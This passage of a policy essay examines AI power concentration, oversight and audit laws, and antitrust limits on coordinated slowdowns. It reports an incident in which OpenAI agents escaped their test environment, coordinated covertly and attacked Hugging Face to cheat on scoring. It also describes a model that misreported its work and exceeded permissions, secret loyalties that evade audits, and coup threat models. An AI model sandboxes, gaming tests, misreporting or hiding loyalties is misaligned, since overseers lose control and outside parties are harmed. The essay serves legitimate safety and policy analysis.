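The developer influences all of these answers, because its rules limit what the employer can make the assistant do. Both the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution restrict how far a business can turn a model against the people who use it. These restrictions should help the packer, but the developer can change them.

### Orders that nobody refuses

Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

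Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle, because human soldiers and officials can refuse an order but a system built to obey will carry it out. A head of state could replace the people he depends on with AI systems openly loyal to him. Or executives at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty to themselves into systems that the army or the civil service later buys. Such a loyalty might spread, since AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people at a leading developer could have sole access to abilities useful for a coup, such as hacking and planning.

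Better alignment makes the openly loyal army more dangerous, because its leader has fewer people to persuade and less reason to fear that his orders will fail. This is a serious argument against treating alignment with owners as progress in itself. The danger is still hypothetical, because armies consist mostly of people, and a leader who captured the government would need many others to keep the power stations and hospitals running. It grows only as AI becomes able to replace these soldiers and workers.

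Less dramatic versions could come sooner. A manager whose boss tells him to hide safety complaints can stall or call a journalist, but an obedient system would hide them. Dorsey's plan to run Block without permanent middle managers would remove many of the people who could object in this way.

A leader who replaces his soldiers with AI systems also gives up the people who could restrain those systems for him. If the systems are less loyal than he believes, a successful coup could leave them in power instead of him.

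### Building in a refusal

One proposed remedy is to make advanced AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf, refuse to do anything illegal, even when it would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines this proposal, which O'Keefe and colleagues drew from the law of agency, the law covering employees, brokers and others who act for someone else. Agency law assumes that an employee who commits fraud on her boss's orders is still responsible for it, partly so that bosses cannot profit by passing harmful work to others. An AI agent cannot go to prison, so if it were given the same order, other people would lose the protection that an employee's fear of punishment gives them. A built-in duty to refuse would restore some of that protection.

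*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes several difficulties with this approach. Some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get around rules written to stop people from manipulating financial markets. Many offences also depend on what the offender intended, and it is unclear how to apply that test to a machine.

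A bigger problem for people who fear the owners is that most of the owners' power is legal. An employer can usually replace its staff with software, and a company can lobby for weaker rules, without asking any system to break the law. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law. Law-following AI is most useful against a sudden and plainly illegal seizure of power. Even then, both sides in a coup usually claim to be acting legally, and the system would have to determine which claim is correct.

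Anthropic's constitution adds to the law's protection by telling Claude, Anthropic's model, to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. People who fear the systems may be uneasy about a model that judges its owner's orders, since it might refuse good orders too. The risk is smaller if the model only declines to help and doesn't resist correction, because refusing in this way doesn't give it control.

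But a company can retrain a model that refuses, which is harder to do to a soldier. The refusal therefore protects the public only if someone outside the company would notice that the company had removed it and could do something about it.

Publishing the specification helps because customers and journalists can compare the model's behaviour with the company's promises and see when a new edition drops one. But publication does not show that the company trained the model as the document describes, or that the same rules apply to models it keeps for itself.

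A published specification would not reveal a hidden loyalty either. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave models a hidden loyalty to a politician and found that tests from the outside mostly missed it, while checking the training data worked better. Outsiders can check that data only if the developer lets them or the law requires the developer to, so this repair depends on the audits and legal duties that the next section examines.

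### What if the owners can't align them either?

Those who fear the systems reply, with good reason, that an obedient army of machines is possible only if alignment works. If it doesn't, neither the owners nor regulators nor the public will have control. Social alignment needs the same technical foundation. A society that had agreed on its goals would still have to convey them to the system and get it to act on them, and a public laboratory would face this problem just as OpenAI does.

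So some alignment research is necessary under either diagnosis, at least if people want to use powerful AI at all. That doesn't mean people can wait until the technical work is finished to decide whose goals count. If a company learns to make its systems obey before anyone has limited what it may order them to do, it gains power in the meantime and can use that power to oppose those limits.

Successfully aligning individual systems would not prevent the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose tenants' AI assistants write their appeals to the housing office, and the office's own system answers them. After some years, nobody at the office can explain why appeals succeed, and tenants can no longer find an official to persuade.

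Social alignment covers effects on people other than the operator, but each system contributes only a tiny part of the loss of control, much as one car contributes to a traffic jam. To prevent that loss, a system would have to predict what thousands of others will do and sometimes refuse a task that is harmless on its own. Customers would probably prefer a rival's system that did the task. Setting a rule for the whole housing service, such as a right to speak to an official, seems more practical than expecting each assistant to judge when to refuse.

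### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped their closed environment during internal tests of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's own investigation, described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), found that an experimental model it did not plan to release was mainly responsible. The model's agents, which were copies working on separate tasks, had found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not permitted. Many of them were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

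OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would be useful and because they tended to help each other.

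The researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information from their report. They took no payment and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They did not check OpenAI's own report or its plans for preventing another incident.

People who hold the AI-power diagnosis can point out that no human ordered any of this. OpenAI wanted the models to solve the tasks within limits, and the models ignored those limits, which is a failure of direct alignment. Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI found that training a forerunner of the experimental model had rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the test environment, and that these attempts became more common during the training.

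The agents also influenced each other. One hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued without them. This adds to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about individual systems, because a group can do harm even when some of its members behave well.

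Still, it was far from a takeover. The agents were trying to raise their score, not to gain power over people, and they failed to raise it because OpenAI's actual scoring did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

Those who see the owners' power as the problem can point to OpenAI's decisions. The company tested models that were good at hacking and gave them fewer safeguards than its customers' models have. It already had software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, it found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

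OpenAI also had early warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

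The intrusion at Hugging Face shows that a private company could put other people's systems at risk without asking them, since Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. This fits Korinek and Balwit's idea of a failure of social alignment, in which an operator harms others. It is weaker evidence that AI makes its owners more powerful, because OpenAI did not want the attack and gained nothing from it.

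CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security, which seems right. Better safeguards would probably have stopped this attack, but OpenAI needed them because its models were willing and able to carry it out. The test results suggest that people can still control such models if a company makes the effort.

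Monitoring may become harder. The monitoring software reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's next model behaved better in alignment tests than its predecessor but was harder to monitor this way. A company that relies on such monitoring would then have less evidence that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere.

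### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a very difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that also took part in the attack, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. The improvement is large, but OpenAI both designed the test and trained the model, and by then it knew what kind of failure it wanted to prevent.

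Later the same month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

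Part of the difficulty is that customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new version was less likely to stop before finishing a task, but more likely to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said this balance was hard to find. OpenAI still had to investigate why the model had become worse at staying within its limits.

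A developer therefore cannot assume that an update will be as well aligned as the model it replaces, even if the earlier model did very well in tests. OpenAI caught the problem before the public could use GPT-6.1, so it cancelled a planned release. But the reliability of such checks depends on how well the tests match real use and whether the company is willing to accept a delay.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently paused training its most capable systems and cut off their internet access before resuming. Cutting off access limits the damage a misaligned model can do during training, but it does not make the model better aligned. Customers who want an agent to book travel or file documents will have to restore its internet access.

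OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 back, because businesses will not keep paying for an agent that misreports its work or does things they did not ask for. Companies have much less to gain from holding back a model that serves its customers well at other people's expense. For example, an employer may be very happy with a system that monitors its packers exactly as instructed, and the employer, not the packers, decides whether to renew the contract.

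## Do oversight requirements restrain owners as well as systems?

The law could make somebody check the packers' monitoring system even if the employer is happy with it. Legislators use "oversight" for two such requirements. One makes a person review an AI system's decisions. For example, a benefits officer might have to approve each refusal before it goes out. The other lets an outsider inspect the company that built the system. The benefits officer works for the agency that uses the system, so she may correct the system's mistakes but can hardly restrain her employer. An inspector might restrain the company as well as the system, depending on who pays him and what he can do when he finds a problem.

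### A person behind every decision

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and switch them off. The design must also help that person stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but days earlier amendments postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

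Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. He objects that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require, and that the policies therefore give agencies an excuse to use unreliable systems while the official who approved the decision takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that people can check it effectively. The public could then review that evidence.

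Later experiments mostly support his first objection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group averaged 73.3%, while the doctors who received sound advice averaged 84.9%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the bad advice must have lowered the first group's average score on the other three by about 23 points.

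In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job applicants for 16 occupations. People who worked alone or with an unbiased system chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the system favoured one race, participants favoured that race too, in up to 90% of cases. They took part online and had no job to fill, so professional recruiters might be more careful.

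In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In later discussions, the researchers found that reviewers often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This matters if human disempowerment comes from the owners' power, because a reviewer who shares her employer's priorities won't restrain him even if she notices every error.

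Some evidence, however, suggests that human reviewers can catch a system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines staff in Pennsylvania who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When a fault made their software show some wrong risk scores for a time, the staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view. California's new rule on dismissals, which requires the reviewer to look at evidence such as personnel files, is therefore more promising than one that requires only a signature.

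### Why review becomes nominal

Checking a system's decisions takes time, and organisations usually buy these systems to save time. Suppose an insurer's system decides 10,000 claims a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take about 240 people working seven hours each. If the insurer employs only five people to do it, they have less than 13 seconds per claim.

Something similar has happened without advanced AI. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a way to speed up payments. Some systems act too fast for even a nominal check. For example, nobody could have individually approved the messages between the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

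Reviewers may also get worse at their job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who look for bowel growths that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before they got used to AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, but the result fits Kulveit and colleagues' worry that people stop practising skills that AI takes over.

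The five reviewers at the insurer would do better to choose 210 claims at random each day and check them properly. If 2% of the system's decisions are wrong, they would find about four of the day's 200 mistakes. This wouldn't help most of the people whose claims the system got wrong, but after a month the reviewers would know what kind of mistakes it makes. Someone from outside would then have to make the insurer fix them, because its own employees can't.

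### Inspecting the company

Most laws on frontier developers rely on self-reporting by the companies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California's 2025 law, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The table compares the stronger rules with these laws and with companies' voluntary commitments.

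| Rule or promise | Who inspects | What they may see | Who pays them | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Documents and the model, including source code | The Commission | The Commission can demand that a company restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | An auditor the company hires, if it wants one | What the company agrees to show | The company, at market rates | No |
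| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor the company hires, yearly from 2028 | Everything reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | The company, whatever the result | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No yearly outside auditor | The developer's own reports | Nobody | Not through an audit |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier at the largest developers | Verifiers see unredacted records at any time | Presumably the developer, which hires them | A verifier can alert the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend a model |
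| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | No common method | Presumably the company | No legal power |
| Evaluators inside companies | Outsiders whom the company admits | What the company agrees to | It depends on the agreement | No legal power |

The EU has the strongest powers already in force. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not approve models before release, and it has had these powers too briefly for anyone to know how firmly it will use them.

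Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Each developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, an auditor must report every year on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its plan. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it can require that they be read on its premises and forbid note-taking.

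The developer also writes the plan, so the auditor mostly checks whether the developer has kept its own promises. If it has not, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is about half an hour's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is eleven days' revenue.

California chose a voluntary scheme, in which no developer has to hire an auditor. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. If a company is sued over harm from its AI, a good audit could help its defense, because the law makes the audit relevant but not conclusive evidence. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 together with a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a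 register of auditors, according to CIO Dive. According to a summary reproduced by CalMatters, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and the state can remove those who break the rules.

### A federal bill and a White House promise

The FRONTIER Act would go further than any state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office, developers with over $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years would need a licensed verifier as well as a yearly auditor. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which is a harder test than whether the company followed its own plan. A verifier who decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would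 have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or even internal use.

The bill has not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The July version would override state laws on frontier safety, including Illinois's audit requirement, but the new version would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This addresses the AI-power diagnosis more directly than most audit rules do, because outsiders would learn when people are leaving the design of AI to AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which should help Trahan, but President Trump can veto what they pass.

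Trump prefers to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give the reports to an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies will meet regularly to settle standards among themselves.

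The board committee could help protect a company's owners from its managers and AI systems, since a chief executive can't easily hide an auditor's report from the committee. But directors answer to the owners, so the committee does little to protect anyone else from them.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An auditor who comes once a year will miss a lot at a company that releases several models a year. Also in September, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators who work inside the company, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in an essay. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work there every day could see how staff respond to a warning, and they might have asked in May why OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet.

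The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much such evaluators depend on the company hosting them. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in free computing credits for the work, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item posted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. They used the credits on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Their report was critical, and none of this shows that they went easy on OpenAI, but an evaluator who needs that much free computing power from a company would find it hard to continue after a quarrel with it.

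Banks have had inspectors on their premises for decades. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that its staff were often too deferential to the banks, and one person told him they had seen examiners adopt a bank's point of view within three weeks. AI companies may win over their evaluators even more easily, because many evaluators share interests with the companies' staff, know them socially and could earn much more there. Moving evaluators to a different company every year or two would help, as would a ban on taking a job with a company soon after inspecting it.

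### Do these rules protect the biggest companies?

Critics of AI safety laws often say that large companies want them because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The cost of an audit, like a flat licence fee for data, is a greater burden for small companies. If the critics are right, inspection could worsen the problem of owners' power by concentrating it in fewer companies.

The argument has some support from European privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites as the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the websites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15%. They mostly kept the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of this effect disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. Unlike the American laws on frontier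 AI, which apply only above certain thresholds, the regulation covers small companies as well as large ones.

Thresholds matter because compliance takes a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. A 2021 study for the European Commission by Renda and colleagues estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The upper setup figure is a third of annual revenue for a company that earns €1 million, but less than 0.1% for one that earns €500 million. An audit of a frontier developer would probably cost much more. If it cost $5 million a year, over twelve times the value of the credits used in the OpenAI inquiry, a company just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, a company with $50 billion would pay 0.01%, and a start-up below the threshold would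 pay nothing.

The law could favour the largest companies over medium-sized ones, but the burden is small compared with the cost of competing. New York's law covers only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A $5 million audit would add less than 5% to the cost of such a model, which a company able to raise $100 million could presumably afford.

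Revenue is still an awkward measure. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions SSI, a developer with about 320 words on its website, which the post says was worth $32 billion at last report. A developer like that could train a very powerful model and avoid Illinois's audit requirement if it sold almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would apply to developers that have spent $1 billion on AI in three years, but only if they also have more than $50 million in revenue. Dropping the revenue condition would close the gap without affecting ordinary start-ups, which don't have $1 billion to spend.

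### How companies shape the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules, or the people who enforce them, to serve its own interests. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly about capture leading to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems politicians discuss, and 13 named direct advocacy. These are opinions from a small group, but recent events fit them fairly well.

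The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to SB 813's author to oppose the California bill. It welcomed amendments made the day before, which removed a planned state commission and minimum standards and made clear that audits were voluntary. But it objected that letting courts consider an audit might push companies into getting one. A company that wanted regulation to burden its rivals would be unlikely to object to that. The law also requires the working groups advising on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but they will help write the tests for their own employers.

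In June Trump asked, by executive order, for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says Trump had put off signing the 90-day version after objections from the industry, including from the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

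Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, says that both large developers and safety advocates already support third-party auditing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The developers' support might be sincere, or they might expect audits to be mild and a federal law to replace stricter state laws. It can be hard to tell which until someone proposes an auditor the companies don't choose. On present evidence, the danger that large companies will weaken inspection looks greater than the danger that they will use it to shut out competitors.

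### What would make an inspection bind the owners?

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories used to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants. For some of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and the factories then polluted less.

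Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but a developer can still switch auditors the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. The state already charges developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. It could also collect the audit fees and assign auditors at random, though there may be too few qualified auditors for this to work well at first. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

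Publication gives the findings to people the company does not control. Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it. They must describe and justify any redactions, but the copies they send to state officials may be redacted too. Journalists could still compare reports from year to year, and employees who know that a report is misleading could tell the state, since the law protects those who work on safety from retaliation. The White House accord instead sends the auditor's findings to a committee of the company's own board, which can withhold embarrassing findings from the public.

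An inspector who cannot halt a model must rely on embarrassment or a fine, and a developer close to releasing a model worth billions of dollars may prefer to pay $3 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, ignoring a suspension could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and doing so deliberately would be a crime. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also asked Congress to create a power to halt dangerous models.

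The president could abuse this power, since the Commerce Secretary works for him, by threatening a company that had criticised him or refused to build what he wanted. The bill partly limits this danger. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, the Secretary must justify an order if the company challenges it, and courts can overturn it. A similar power would be harder for one person to misuse if an independent agency held it.

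Even a strict inspector would check only what the law requires. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. An owner who replaces his staff, monitors those who remain and spends the savings on lobbying does not create a catastrophic risk under this definition. Legislators who also fear the owners could have auditors search training data for hidden loyalties and report who inside the company can use its most capable models. Illinois has made a small start by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

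## Should AI companies be allowed to agree to slow down?

A developer that delays a model to fix a problem an inspector found may lose customers to rivals that carry on. A coordinated slowdown, in which competing AI developers agree to limit the pace of development, would spare each that loss. Many people who fear AI systems want governments to allow it, but it looks like a cartel to people who fear their owners, because a few very rich companies would be agreeing to give their customers less.

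### Why an agreement to slow down is suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, an agreement between competitors to fix prices or produce less is illegal "per se" if it has no other purpose, and the court does not consider whether it did any good. If the agreement is part of a legitimate joint project, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs its benefits for competition against its harms.

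If three bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, they save on flour and bread becomes more expensive. Similarly, AI developers that agreed to train fewer models would save a great deal of money, and their customers would wait longer for better products. Holland & Knight warn that the developers' agreement would be unlikely to survive in court if the court saw it as purely a restriction on output, even if the safety argument for it were compelling.

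Safety is a weak defence under the rule of reason too. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had chosen competition, and that a profession could not escape the law by arguing that competition was bad in its own case. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing leads to dangerous models.

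The law treats warnings about threats very differently. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies were unlikely to have antitrust problems if they shared technical information, such as how to recognise an attack or defend against it, but did not share prices, output or business plans. By the same logic, OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents got out of their test environment in July, so that Anthropic could check its own. The statement would protect OpenAI much less if the company asked Anthropic to hold back its next model until both had fixed the problem. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate on release dates or the pace of development.

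A safety standard can also limit output. Frontier developers already share testing methods and publicly commit to common thresholds for releasing models. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a threshold influences when a competitor's model can reach the market.

Companies have also had little official guidance on what cooperation antitrust law allows. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, suggested protecting research partnerships below a 25% market share. Any partnership that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably be well above that. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to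 Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

### From a staff letter to a lawsuit

In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, replied that antitrust law might prevent it. In July, employees in the AI industry published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive used the phrase and linked to the employees' campaign.

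*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could act together against their instructions. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment research now could greatly reduce the risk.

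His first step is to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. The second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". For example, a model that could break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer could train it further or release it. Holland & Knight add that developers might limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI design new AI. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

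Amodei accepts that some of the second step would be "legally challenging", and in a footnote he suggests government mediation or antitrust waivers. He also asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A waiver for conversations would not let competitors limit each other's computing power. By October, AI companies were seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

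Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already proposed a smaller exemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured it in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. This would protect a warning about a dangerous model but probably not an agreement to stop training it. Congress passed no new AI law between Amodei's essay and early December, according to an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan.

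OpenAI did not think it needed an exemption. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one. But those talks seem to have been about cooperating on safety, not slowing down, so his remark doesn't settle whether the companies could lawfully do what Amodei wants.

Within ten days of the essay, a proposed class action accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Courts do not infer one merely because competitors behave alike, and all of these companies had their own reasons to be more careful after July. Sam Altman did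 publicly agree with Amodei within hours, but he specifically promised to match the access for evaluators, which a company can grant without delaying anything.

The suit could still discourage cooperation, because people who win antitrust cases receive three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month for a year. They would have lost $480 million, and the companies would owe them $1.44 billion.

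### Enforcers from both parties say no

Andrew Ferguson, Trump's FTC chair, responded on 15 September that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that new rules would keep smaller competitors out while the exemption let the established companies work together. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few "commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

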